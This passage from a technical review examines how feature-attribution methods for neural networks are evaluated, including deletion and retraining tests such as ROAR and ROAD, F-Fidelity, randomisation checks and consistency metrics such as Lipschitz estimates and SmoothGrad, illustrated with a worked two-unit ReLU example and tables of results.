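The first term is the change in the output that the explanation predicts, and the second is the actual change. Let $f$ be a class score before the softmax. If $x$ and $x-I$ lie in the same linear region, with weights $w$ and bias $b$, then $f(x)=w^{\top}x+b$ and $f(x-I)=w^{\top}(x-I)+b$. The actual change is then $w^{\top}I$, which is also the change that the exact weights $w$ predict. Their infidelity is therefore zero for any distribution of $I$ that keeps $x-I$ in this region.

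This guarantee does not hold outside the region. For the two-unit network from earlier at $(1,\,0.5)$, the weights $(1,-3)$ predict that setting both features to zero raises the score by 0.5. The score actually falls by 0.5, so the error is 1. The table gives the mean squared error of three explanations for three kinds of change. Dividing the removal scores and Shapley values by the feature values turns them into rates, so they can be compared with the weights.

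| Explanation | Rates | Lower one feature by 0.1 | Set one feature to zero | Set both to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | (1, −3) | 0 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Removal of one feature at a time | (0.5, −3) | 0.001 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Shapley values, zero baseline | (1.25, −1.5) | 0.012 | 0.563 | 0 |

Each explanation is perfect for one kind of change and wrong for the other two. Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that the gradient is optimal for tiny changes to single features, removal scores are optimal when single features are set to zero, and Shapley values are optimal for a particular distribution over subsets. The distribution of changes a researcher picks therefore largely determines which explanation scores best. An infidelity score for large changes can neither prove nor refute a claim of local exactness.

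The same effect appears in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, May 2026), which benchmarked LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets. The models were logistic regressions, random forests and boosted trees, not neural networks. One metric, the faithfulness estimate, perturbs features and correlates the explanation's scores with the resulting changes in the prediction. Across groups of models with similar accuracy, feature ablation averaged between 0.79 and 0.99, KernelSHAP between 0.21 and 0.57, and LIME between −0.10 and 0.50. Pereira and colleagues attribute ablation's lead to the similarity between the method and the metric. They are surely right, since ablation also replaces one feature at a time and records the change in the prediction.

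A second metric, selectivity, removes features cumulatively in order of importance, and it hardly separated the methods. For correctly classified samples from models with F1 scores of 70% to 75%, the averages were 0.495 for LIME, 0.500 for KernelSHAP and 0.488 for ablation, where lower is better. Either the three methods order the features about equally well or the metric is too coarse, and scoring a random order would help to decide which. The study could also have compared the explanations with exact references. A logistic regression's weights can be read directly, and the smallest dataset has four features, so its exact Shapley values could be computed from 16 subsets, fewer than the 200 samples KernelSHAP drew per explanation.

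### What replaces a removed feature?

A network can't process a picture with holes in it, so removed pixels must be replaced with something. Petsiuk and colleagues note that the replacement can create false evidence. For example, a classifier may mistake an oval patch of a photograph on a plain canvas for a balloon. They therefore start the insertion test from a blurred picture. For the deletion test they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often guess what a small blurred area contains from its surroundings.

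In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much filling in deleted pixels lowers a network's accuracy. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on pictures altered the same way, accuracy was 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the pictures had therefore survived, and the original network failed largely because it had never seen such pictures. This means a deletion curve can be steep because the inputs are unfamiliar rather than because the explanation is good.

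The choice of filling also changes which explanation scores best, even for a linear model. In the earlier example, blackening a pixel with value 0.9 and weight 2 lowered the score more than blackening one with value 0.1 and weight 3. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 reverses the order, because it changes the score by 1.0 on average for the first pixel and 1.5 for the second. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that, for linear models, zero filling makes gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, RISE and removal optimal for deletion. They also prove that added noise favours the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

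When more than 15 attribution methods were tested on a ResNet-50 with 11 ways of filling in removed pixels, the deletion ranking depended heavily on the filling. The insertion ranking was more stable, but about 80% of the insertion score came from off-distribution pictures, identified by their distance to the nearest training picture in the network's own features. Insertion starts from an almost empty picture, so it mostly rewards explanations that quickly bring the picture back to something familiar. If all fillings share this problem, agreement between them doesn't show that the ranking is valid. Deletion, by contrast, collected most of its score while the pictures were still close to the training data.

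Fillings that removed more information also took the pictures further from the training data. To improve this trade-off, Picard and colleagues computed a filling for each network, an image that brings the activations just before the output layer close to zero. It removed more information and kept the pictures closer to the training data. This result partly follows from the design, because an image with zero activations cannot be very far from training images in a space made of those activations. It is also unclear whether half a photograph joined to half of this image is a natural input for the network.

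### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed to make the altered pictures familiar by retraining. Their procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), works as follows:

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test picture.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures and measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures.
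4. Repeat the training five times, and compare the result with random removal and with an edge filter.

An explanation counts as better if removing the pixels it ranks as most important lowers accuracy more. The test covered 18 attribution methods on ImageNet, a collection of bird photographs and a collection of food photographs, which took 540 altered datasets. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop (a gradient method that discards negative signals) did worse than random removal. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages squared gradients over noisy copies of an image, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the gradients over those copies, did far better than random removal.

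Hooker and colleagues also checked ROAR on synthetic data with 16 features, only 4 of which carry information. They used the worst possible ranking, which puts those 4 last. When they did not retrain the model, accuracy fell early, as it would with a good ranking. When they did retrain it, accuracy correctly stayed level until they had removed the 12 uninformative features, or 75% of the total.

*GANMEX* (2020) objects that ROAR scores a new network, so the result is more informative about whether a method finds the key features of the dataset than about one trained model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network changes, but argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative for the original network too. This argument is weaker when accuracy does not drop. Suppose $x_2$ is a copy of $x_1$ and the network uses only $x_1$, so the exact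 explanation is $(1,0)$. After $x_1$ is removed, a new network learns to use $x_2$ and loses no accuracy, so ROAR gives the exact explanation the worst possible score. ROAR measures what another network can still learn from the data, so it tests explanations against something closer to the data ground truth.

Another problem with retraining is that the new network can learn to recognise the shape of the removed region. If an explanation marks a bird precisely, removing the marked pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) explains that networks retrained on a fixed filling come to rely on such traces of the mask. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) hides the outline by filling each hole with values interpolated from the surrounding pixels, plus a little noise. With this filling, the rankings with and without retraining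 had a correlation of 0.84 when the test removed the most important pixels first and 0.94 when it removed the least important first. The resulting method, ROAD (remove and debias), skips retraining and tests the original network.

Both ROAR and ROAD can favour smooth maps. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each picture in a dataset of bird photographs at random, without using any information about the network. A retrained network reached 71% accuracy when scattered pixels were removed, but 28% when one solid rectangle was removed. They then blurred real attribution maps with two standard filters. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 74 and 76 of 81 comparisons for the two filters, and the ROAD score in 76 and 78.

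Blurring may also bring a real improvement by suppressing noise, which makes the existing information easier to use, but this cannot explain the rectangles. In the original study, Hooker and colleagues observed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects while other methods removed scattered pixels, so the bias may also explain part of the success of these two methods. In experiments by Song and colleagues, the smoothness of the maps alone explained 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy across methods. They recommend reporting smoothness next to the score.

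### Making the network used to gaps

A cheaper repair trains one network on random gaps and uses it to test every explanation. Since the gaps in training do not depend on any explanation, the network cannot learn what a particular method's masks look like. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, fine-tune the original network on inputs with up to a fraction $\beta$ of the features missing. Their main score is the drop in accuracy

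$$\mathrm{FFid}^+=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big(\mathbb 1[f(x_i)=y_i]-P\big[f(\chi(x_i))=y_i\big]\Big),$$

where $f$ is the fine-tuned network, $y_i$ is the correct label, and $\mathbb 1$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The function $\chi$ removes a random part of the highest-ranked features and never more than the fraction $\beta$ of the whole input, so the gaps are no larger than those in training.

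To test the score, Zheng and colleagues replaced growing shares of an explanation with noise. More noise should make the explanation worse, so the correct order is known. The table shows how well three metrics recovered this order for Grad-CAM heatmaps when they removed the important pixels. A value of 1 means the correct order, and −1 means the reverse.

| Metric | CIFAR-100 pictures | Tiny ImageNet pictures |
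|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | −0.81 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | −0.99 | −0.63 |
| F-Fidelity | 0.60 | 1.00 |

ROAR ranked the noisiest heatmaps as best on both datasets. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to leakage through the masks and possibly to difficulties in retraining. When the test kept the important pixels and removed others, all three metrics ranked the heatmaps in exactly the known order. That order assumes that the original heatmap was good, since adding noise to a poor heatmap may not make it worse.

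Fine-tuning changes the network less than training from scratch, but the objection about testing a different network still applies unless the fine-tuned network is the one that people will use. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) meets this condition by including masked words in the fine-tuning of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and reports no loss of performance on any of 16 datasets. Someone who can decide how to train a network can therefore prepare it for removal tests with little loss of performance, at least for models of this kind, but an auditor who receives a finished network cannot.

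*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* ranked 23 attribution methods using networks fine-tuned on photographs with one missing patch. Integrated Gradients could beat both Grad-CAM-style and perturbation methods in this test, although it did worse than random removal under ROAR. The two results are compatible because this test measures the drop for each patch in a lightly adapted network, while ROAR measures what a new network can learn from the leftover pixels. The study also found that the sign of the attributions matters more than people had assumed.

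### Replacing a feature with something realistic

Another repair leaves the network unchanged and uses a generative model to paint a plausible background over the removed area, so that the result looks like an ordinary photograph. Picard and colleagues object that this works only if the network ignores the background. If a classifier recognises huskies by snow and an explanation correctly marks the snow, the generator paints new snow in its place. The prediction stays the same, so the correct explanation gets a bad score. If the explanation wrongly marks the dog, the generator replaces the dog with more snow.

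Realistic replacements are safer when the experimenter specifies what should appear instead, for example grass. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (November 2026), on systems that flag unusual events in video, regenerates the input instead of retraining the model. As a control, it also deletes the same number of items at random. Any regeneration may introduce small changes, so only a difference from the effect of random deletions is evidence for the explanation. Another check would be to regenerate the input without removing anything and confirm that the prediction stays the same.

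### Planting a signal in natural data

One can also add a feature that the network has to use, rather than remove features. Clark and colleagues tried this with a watermark on dog pictures, but the dogs were also visible, so the networks could partly solve the task without the watermark. Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, prevented this for natural images and text by reassigning the labels as well as altering the inputs.

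Suppose a coin flip decides the label of each photograph, and a small mark appears in the corner whenever the label is 1. Nothing else in the picture is related to the label, so a network that ignores the mark is right half the time on average on new pictures. A network with 95% accuracy on new pictures must therefore be using the mark, and an explanation that gives the mark no credit is wrong.

The test still has limits. High accuracy proves that the network uses the mark, but not that it uses only the mark. If it also compares the corner with neighbouring pixels, for instance, an explanation that highlights those pixels could be right. When the mark is absent, the correct evidence is the empty corner, which many methods will not highlight. The test also requires training a new network on an artificial task with a single strong cue. A method that fails to find this cue has a serious defect,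 but one that finds it may still miss several weak cues in a network trained on the original labels.

### Randomising the network

An explanation of what a network has learned should change if the learning is undone. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) introduced two tests of this. As Picard and colleagues describe them, one progressively replaces the network's weights with random ones, and the other trains the network on random labels, so it cannot learn anything real about the classes. The tests showed that some methods' maps depended mainly on the input picture. An edge filter, for example, produces the same convincing outline of a bird whether the network is trained or random.

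However, a method can pass this test without explaining anything. A program that returns fresh random numbers each time gets a perfect score, because its map changes completely after randomisation. The test can therefore rule methods out, but its scores are not a basis for ranking the ones that pass.

Failing the randomisation test can also be misleading. Suppose 150 of the 784 pixels in a picture of a digit are bright and the rest are zero. Gradient times input gives every black pixel a score of zero, both before and after randomisation. With a black baseline, those zeros are correct for both networks. The 150 pixels with the largest absolute scores will normally be the same in both maps, even though their scores may have changed entirely, so whether the method passes depends on how the researcher compares the maps.

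The test often randomises the output layer first and works backwards. Binder and colleagues criticised this top-down version in 2023, and Hedström and colleagues explored repairs in 2024. One reason for caution follows from the closed form for exact weights. The weights for a class are a mixture of the gradients of the last hidden units, and randomising only the output layer changes the proportions of the mixture but not the gradients. The clothing networks of Chu and colleagues have just two units in the last hidden layer, so the exact weights before and after this step would be mixtures of the same two maps and could look alike, even though both are exactly right. A fairer test for these networks would also compute the exact weights of the randomised network and check whether the explanation changes in the same way.

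### What people mark as important

The easiest reference to obtain for real data is often an existing human annotation, such as a box around an object or a highlighted phrase in a review. The datasets in *ERASER* all include passages that annotators marked as supporting the answer. Comparing an explanation with such annotations measures its plausibility. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road. An explanation that shows the road is correct, but a comparison with the box around the car counts the road as an error.

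Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a person who sees an unexpected heatmap cannot tell whether the explanation or the network is at fault. Even a heatmap that highlights the object, as expected, may be a faulty explanation of a faulty network. Higher agreement with annotators is therefore no reason to call one attribution method more faithful than another.

Annotations become useful once other evidence supports the explanation. If exact weights or a well-controlled removal test confirm that a skin-cancer classifier relies on pixels outside a doctor's outline of the lesion, the classifier has a problem. Here the outline is used to judge the network rather than the explanation. Annotations can also help test whether people understand an explanation, which matters if a loan officer or a doctor has to act on it.

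## How is consistency measured, and when is inconsistency a fault?

A consistency test compares explanations with each other instead of with a known answer, so it works on any network and any data, but the results are hard to interpret. When two nearly identical loan applicants get different explanations, the explanation method may be noisy, or the network may treat the applicants differently, in which case correct explanations have to differ.

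The two-unit network from earlier sections, $z=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$, has different exact weights at two nearby points. Its output is 0.85 at $P=(0.75,\,0.30)$ and 0.82 at $Q=(0.70,\,0.29)$. The border $x_1+x_2=1$ lies between them, so the exact weights are $(1,-3)$ at $P$ and $(2,-2)$ at $Q$. Anyone can confirm the difference from the outputs alone, since raising $x_1$ by 0.005 raises the output by 0.005 at $P$ and by 0.010 at $Q$.

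### Similar inputs

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, look for the neighbour of an input whose explanation differs most relative to its distance. Writing $e(x)$ for the explanation of input $x$, their local Lipschitz estimate is

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\frac{\|e(x)-e(x')\|_2}{\|x-x'\|_2}.$$

The weights at $P$ and $Q$ have a cosine similarity of 0.89. The weights are 1.41 apart and the points are 0.051 apart, a ratio of about 28.

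Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used an optimiser to search for the nearby inputs that changed an explanation most. On a classifier of handwritten digits, tiny changes to the picture significantly altered the explanations of every method they tested, and LIME's most of all. In another test, a ResNet recognised a bull mastiff with a probability of 0.7308 in the original photograph and 0.7307 in an altered copy that looked the same, but the two saliency maps were remarkably different. According to *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026), Ghorbani and colleagues (2019) call an interpretation fragile if someone can construct an input that looks identical to the original and gets the same prediction but a substantially different explanation.

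The saliency maps may have been correct despite these results. If the program computed the gradient correctly, the gradient itself changed between the two photographs. The result for LIME is harder to interpret, because its sampling noise alone, divided by a tiny distance, produces a large ratio.

For exact weights, the Lipschitz estimate is 0 inside a linear region but grows without limit as the two points approach a border from opposite sides. For $(0.701,\,0.300)$ and $(0.699,\,0.300)$, it is 707. The estimate therefore mainly shows how close the search got to a border.

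Maximum sensitivity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed together with infidelity, leaves out the division:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\|e(x')-e(x)\|.$$

The nearest border is 0.035 from $P$. The maximum sensitivity of the exact weights at $P$ is therefore 0 for any radius $r$ below 0.035 and 1.41 for a radius slightly above it, so a sensitivity value means little without the radius. Sensitivity also depends on the scale of a method's scores, so halving all the scores halves the sensitivity.

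Relative stability avoids the dependence on scale by comparing percentage changes. From $P$ to $Q$, the weights change by 45% of their length and the input by 6%, a ratio of about 7. Other versions divide by the change in the output, which is only 4% here (a ratio of about 13), or by the change in the values of the hidden units, which is 14% (a ratio of about 3). The hidden units change more than the output does, which suggests that the change in the weights comes from the network.

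### Repeated runs on the same input

The minimum network at $(1,3)$ shows how random sampling makes LIME and KernelSHAP vary between runs. With a zero baseline, its output is 1 if both features are on and 0 for the other three on-off combinations. LIME's regression on all four combinations gave each feature 1/2. Suppose each run instead draws only three of the four.

| Missing combination | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ |
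|---|---|---|
| both on | 0 | 0 |
| only $x_1$ on | 1 | 0 |
| only $x_2$ on | 0 | 1 |
| both off | 1 | 1 |

The four results average to 1/2 for each feature, the same as the full regression, but no single run comes close to that. If the network were linear in the on-off switches, every run would give the same scores. The runs differ because a linear model does not fit the network and each run uses too few samples to average out the misfit.

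KernelSHAP's second source of randomness is the background sample, the rows of data it uses to fill in absent features. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, explained fixed models five times, drawing 100 new background rows each time. In their opening example, two runs for a rejected applicant from the German Credit dataset share none of their top three features. This is an extreme case. For the same type of network, a transformer for tables, the usual top feature ranked first in 96% to 97% of the runs on German Credit and on a diabetes dataset. On Give Me Some Credit, a larger loan dataset, two runs had different top features 42.9% of the time.

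The scores changed little on Give Me Some Credit, so the order probably changed because several features had nearly equal scores. KernelSHAP could use 1,024 samples, enough to cover every subset of the dataset's 10 features, so each run came close to the exact Shapley values for its own 100 background rows. But different rows define a different value function, so those exact values differ slightly between runs. Using more rows reduces the variation, and using the whole dataset removes it, but both require much more computation. Even with 100 rows, one run over 9,000 applicants took about 24 hours on a graphics processor.

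A remedy that takes less computation is to replace the dataset with a few cluster centres, which hardly change from run to run. Hwang and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the variation but often moved the explanations away from those based on the full dataset. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the full-data reference by more than a set threshold in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% when rows were drawn at random.

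When the input and the network stay the same, explanations can only vary because of the method and its settings. This variation is always a defect of the explanation, though often a small one. Averaging $R$ independent runs divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt R$, so a few trial runs are enough to estimate how many runs it takes to get a stable ranking.

### Equivalent networks and transformed inputs

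Two networks that compute the same function should get the same attributions. DeepLIFT failed this requirement on a pair of networks constructed by Sundararajan and colleagues. A natural measure of inconsistency is the largest difference between the two networks' attributions over a set of inputs, compared with a tolerance for rounding error.

An easy way to make such a pair is to shift the data, for example by adding 1 to every feature, and adjust the constants in the first layer to compensate. In the two-unit network, the second hidden unit becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-3)$, the first is unchanged, and the point $P$ moves to $(1.75,\,1.30)$. All predictions stay the same.

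| Method | Original network | Shifted network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, −3) | (1, −3) |
| Gradient times input | (0.75, −0.90) | (1.75, −3.90) |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline in both | (1.46, −0.61) | (3.47, −2.62) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline shifted with the data | (1.46, −0.61) | (1.46, −0.61) |

Gradient times input depends on where the scale's zero is, so it would give a temperature different attributions in Celsius and in Kelvin. Integrated Gradients gives different attributions only if the user forgets to move the baseline to match the new scale. According to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, Kindermans and colleagues found in 2017 that simple transformations of the input change the results of most saliency methods, and that these methods are very sensitive to the reference point.

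Symmetry provides another test. Swapping two columns of a table and the matching columns of the first weight matrix should swap the same two attribution scores. A program that breaks ties by column order will fail this test. The plain gradient can also fail at isolated points, because software usually sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0. For example, $x_1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $x_2-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$ both compute the minimum of $x_1$ and $x_2$, but with this convention their gradients at $(1,1)$ are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, respectively.

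If the two functions are equal and the baseline has moved with the data, any difference between their explanations beyond rounding is a fault of the method. Image tests rarely meet these conditions. Moving a photograph a few pixels to the left should move the heatmap by the same amount only if the network ignores position, and most networks do so only approximately.

### Retrained networks

Caraker and colleagues measured how often retraining reverses the order of two features by importance, which would happen 50% of the time if the order were random. They trained 20 small neural networks on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features and explained them with KernelSHAP. Of the 435 pairs of features, 87% changed order more than 10% of the time. As a control, they explained a single network 20 times with different background samples. The share of pairs that unstable was 11% with samples of 50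 rows and 4% with 200 rows. The worst perimeter and worst area of the cell nuclei, which have a correlation of 0.98, changed order 40% of the time across networks and never in the control.

Sampling noise therefore explains little of the instability. But each retraining also used a new split of the data, so the 87% includes the effects of different training and test sets. In a similar test on boosted decision trees, keeping the split fixed reduced the number of unstable pairs from 162 to 102.

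Apicella and colleagues trained sets of 100 networks on each of five datasets. The networks in a set differed only in their initial weights, only in the order of the training data, only in dropout (which switches off random units during training), or in all three. They then compared the top features of networks that had similar accuracy and predicted the same class. On tabular data, different initial weights generally gave the lowest overlap. On images, the overlap varied less between sources of randomness. Apicella and colleagues suggest that accidental agreement may be more likely on images, because the top 10% of a CIFAR-10 picture contains about 307 values. But two random selections of 10% overlap by 10% on average, regardless of the number of features, so chance cannot explain the difference.

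Either training or sampling can be the larger source of disagreement. Hwang and colleagues found that training usually caused more disagreement on datasets of fewer than 1,000 rows, and sampling caused more on datasets of about 45,000 rows. This makes sense, since more data leaves less room for equally good networks to differ. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) compared five training seeds with five seeds for the explanation method, for networks trained on student data, and found that the training seeds changed the feature scores far more.

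High agreement between retrained networks can also be misleading. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) predicted how authentic people find AI-generated pictures. They froze six existing image networks and trained ten small output networks on top of each. The Grad-CAM heatmaps of the ten versions had an average correlation of 0.99 for four of the image networks, and 0.78 and 0.85 for the other two. High agreement was to be expected because most of each network never changed. Two of the four with a correlation of 0.99 were VGG networks whose predictions had almost no relation to authenticity after accounting for picture quality, so their heatmaps were consistent but explained a judgement about something other than authenticity. Agreement between different image networks was generally weak, and it was close to zero on average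 for heatmaps made by masking pixels.

Low agreement between retrained networks is not a fault in the explanation if the networks do use different features. Averaging the attributions of many networks makes the ranking more stable, but it can take many networks when two features are nearly tied. The order of perimeter and area changed 45% of the time with single boosted-tree models and 30% of the time with averages of 25. Caraker and colleagues report a rate of zero for averages of 50, but they had trained only 50 models, so every average was the same. An average also describes a group of models, while a bank normally has to explain the one it uses.

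Retraining raises the same question about features researchers find inside language models. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) retrained the tool that finds these features and found matches for between 55% and 92% of them, with the lowest share in the largest set.

### Different methods on the same prediction

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* compares two methods by feature agreement, which is the top-$k$ overlap, by sign agreement, and by rank agreement, which counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. At the point $P$, four methods with exactly defined targets give these scores:

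| Method | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ | Top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −3 | $x_2$ |
| Gradient times input | 0.75 | −0.90 | $x_2$ |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 1.46 | −0.61 | $x_1$ |
| Shapley value, zero baseline | 1.18 | −0.33 | $x_1$ |

For the top two features, the gradient and Integrated Gradients have perfect feature and sign agreement but a rank agreement of zero. Both rankings are correct, because the output is more sensitive to $x_2$ near $P$, while most of the difference in output between $P$ and the baseline comes from $x_1$. Disagreement between methods indicates a fault only if they are supposed to compute the same quantity, as KernelSHAP and exact enumeration are when they use the same value function.

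Agreement between methods is also weak evidence, because methods can share a formula. Sarpong and Commey note that one version of layer-wise relevance propagation equals gradient times input in ReLU networks without constant terms. In such networks, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the same scores too, because the output grows in proportion to the input and the slopes are constant along the line from zero. Perfect agreement among these three methods would therefore count as only one piece of evidence.

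*Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) compares explanation methods on networks that link brain scans to behaviour. Integrated Gradients had correlations of at least 0.96 with gradient times input, but −0.35 with plain saliency in one setting. The paper rightly treats the high correlations as agreement between two related methods, which does not establish that either is faithful.

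### Perfect consistency without any information

No consistency test can show that an explanation is right, because a program that returns the same scores, such as $(0.5,-1.5)$, for every input can pass them all. It passes the comparison of neighbouring images, and its Lipschitz estimate and maximum sensitivity are both 0. Its scores are also the same across repeated runs and for equivalent and retrained networks. It would agree perfectly with another method that returned the same numbers.

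Real methods can come close to this. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compared heatmaps before and after replacing all the weights of two image networks with random ones. For LIME and KernelSHAP, the ranking of the pixels changed greatly, but a measure of the heatmaps' visual structure still had a correlation of about 0.86. Both methods score patches that a segmentation program cuts out of the picture, so the patches' outlines stay the same whatever the network does.

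The benchmark by Pereira and colleagues, which tested models for tabular data other than neural networks, shows that a more stable explanation method can be less faithful. They changed each input slightly 20 times and measured the average change in the explanation. For correctly classified samples from models with F1 scores of 90% to 95%, the average change was 0.18 for LIME and 1.36 for KernelSHAP, but LIME scored only 0.13 on the faithfulness estimate, compared with 0.28 for KernelSHAP. LIME may have been stable partly because its settings gave weight only to samples very close to the input, and its ridge regression then shrinks the scores towards zero, where they have little room to change. KernelSHAP's average change probably includes much sampling noise, since each explanation used only 200 random samples. The sensitivity figures also call for some caution, because LIME's average maximum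 change for this group is 0.17, lower than its average change, which is impossible if both come from the same perturbations on the same scale.

A consistency score is therefore informative only alongside evidence that the explanation changes when it should, for example when the network's weights or the class being explained change.

### Smoothing

Some methods gain consistency by averaging, as SmoothGrad does with gradients at noisy copies of the input. For the two-unit network and normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average is

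$$e_\sigma(x)=2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)(1,-1)\;-\;\Phi\!\left(\frac{x_1+x_2-1}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)(1,1),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Each $\Phi$ is the probability that a hidden unit is on for a noisy copy of the input, so the sudden switch at the border becomes a gradual one.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Scores at $P$ | Scores at $Q$ | Lipschitz ratio |
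|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −3) | (2, −2) | 28 |
| 0.1 | (1.36, −2.64) | (1.52, −2.47) | 4.6 |
| 1 | (0.74, −1.76) | (0.73, −1.73) | 0.8 |
| no limit | (0.5, −1.5) | (0.5, −1.5) | 0 |

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves an upper bound on this ratio for SmoothGrad. The bound is proportional to the network's largest gradient and inversely proportional to $\sigma$, so doubling $\sigma$ halves the bound. As $\sigma$ grows without limit, the explanation in the example approaches $(0.5,-1.5)$ at every input.

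Smoothing makes the scores less exact near the input. Raising $x_1$ by 0.02 at $P$ raises the output by 0.020, as the exact weights predict, while the smoothed scores for $\sigma=0.1$ predict 0.027. For larger changes, the smoothed scores can be more accurate. Lowering $x_1$ by 0.2 lowers the output by 0.35, while the exact weights predict a drop of 0.20 and the smoothed scores predict 0.27. SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of the network's average output under noise, and it misleads only when people take it for the gradient of the network itself.

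Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Someone debugging a network needs to see every influence on the output, including erratic ones. Someone studying the phenomenon behind the data needs the features that the network uses consistently across nearby inputs, so the explanation may have to be more stable than the network. This seems right, provided that the user knows which kind of explanation they have.

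Exact explanations can also be consistent. Between $P$ and $Q$, the exact Shapley values with a zero baseline change only from $(1.18,-0.33)$ to $(1.11,-0.29)$, a ratio of about 1.4, and Integrated Gradients changes by a similar amount. Both describe the whole difference from the baseline, which varies smoothly because the network's output has no jumps, whereas the local weights have to jump. A developer who wants stable local weights can change the network, as Chu and colleagues did by training networks with constraints that left nearly all the images of boots and bags in one region.

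### Separating the causes

Comparing several networks, with several runs on each, separates variation due to the method from variation due to training. For one input and one feature, let $s^2_{\text{run}}$ be the average variance between runs on the same network, and let $s^2_{\text{mean}}$ be the variance between the networks' average scores. With $R$ runs per network, those averages still contain some sampling noise, so the estimate of the variance due to training is

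$$s^2_{\text{train}}=s^2_{\text{mean}}-\frac{s^2_{\text{run}}}{R}.$$

Suppose ten runs per network give $s^2_{\text{run}}=0.04$ and $s^2_{\text{mean}}=0.05$. The variance due to training is then 0.046. A single run on a single network has a total variance of 0.086, and the method contributes a little under half of it. The networks need to have the same training data and test inputs, or the training variance will also include the effect of different data.

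Comparing neighbouring inputs requires a target. Let $t(x)$ be the exact quantity that the method is supposed to report and $\varepsilon(x)$ the method's error, after averaging over runs. Then

$$e(x')-e(x)=\big[t(x')-t(x)\big]+\big[\varepsilon(x')-\varepsilon(x)\big].$$

The change in $t$ comes from the network, while the change in $\varepsilon$ comes from the method. Suppose the exact weights $t$ change by $(1,1)$ from $P$ to $Q$, and a method that estimates them returns the scores $(1.1,-2.7)$ at $P$ and $(1.6,-2.3)$ at $Q$. These scores change by only $(0.5,\,0.4)$, so the method looks about twice as consistent as the exact weights. But its error $\varepsilon$ changes by $(-0.5,-0.6)$, so it missed about half of a real change in the network.

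For a ReLU network, $t$ comes from the closed form. For a network with smooth activations, backpropagation gives the exact gradient, and someone who sees only the outputs can estimate it by changing each feature slightly at both inputs, as in the comparison of $P$ and $Q$ at the start. Shapley values are the target when the problem is small enough to compute them. The same equation applies to one input and two trained networks, where the change in $t$ measures how much the networks actually differ.

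A lender who has to give reasons for a refusal can remove the variation between runs with more computation. If the reasons still differ between two similar applicants, and the exact target differs in the same way, the lender has learned something about the network and may want to reconsider using it. Retraining the network could change the reasons given to the same applicant, but that does not make today's reasons wrong.

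## Can the metrics themselves be trusted?

Researchers test a metric much as they test an explanation method, using cases where they know the correct result. A known correct explanation should score better than a corrupted or random one. The ranking of explanation methods should not depend on arbitrary settings, and metrics for the same property should agree.

A metric can fail even the first of these checks. For the two-unit network from earlier sections, the exact weights at $(1,\,0.5)$ are $(1,-3)$. The table compares the infidelity of these weights with that of two wrong explanations. Infidelity is the mean squared error of the predicted changes in the output.

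| Explanation | Lower one feature by 0.1 | Set both features to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights, (1, −3) | 0 | 1 |
| Swapped weights, (−3, 1) | 0.16 | 9 |
| Invented numbers, (100, −199) | 241 | 0 |

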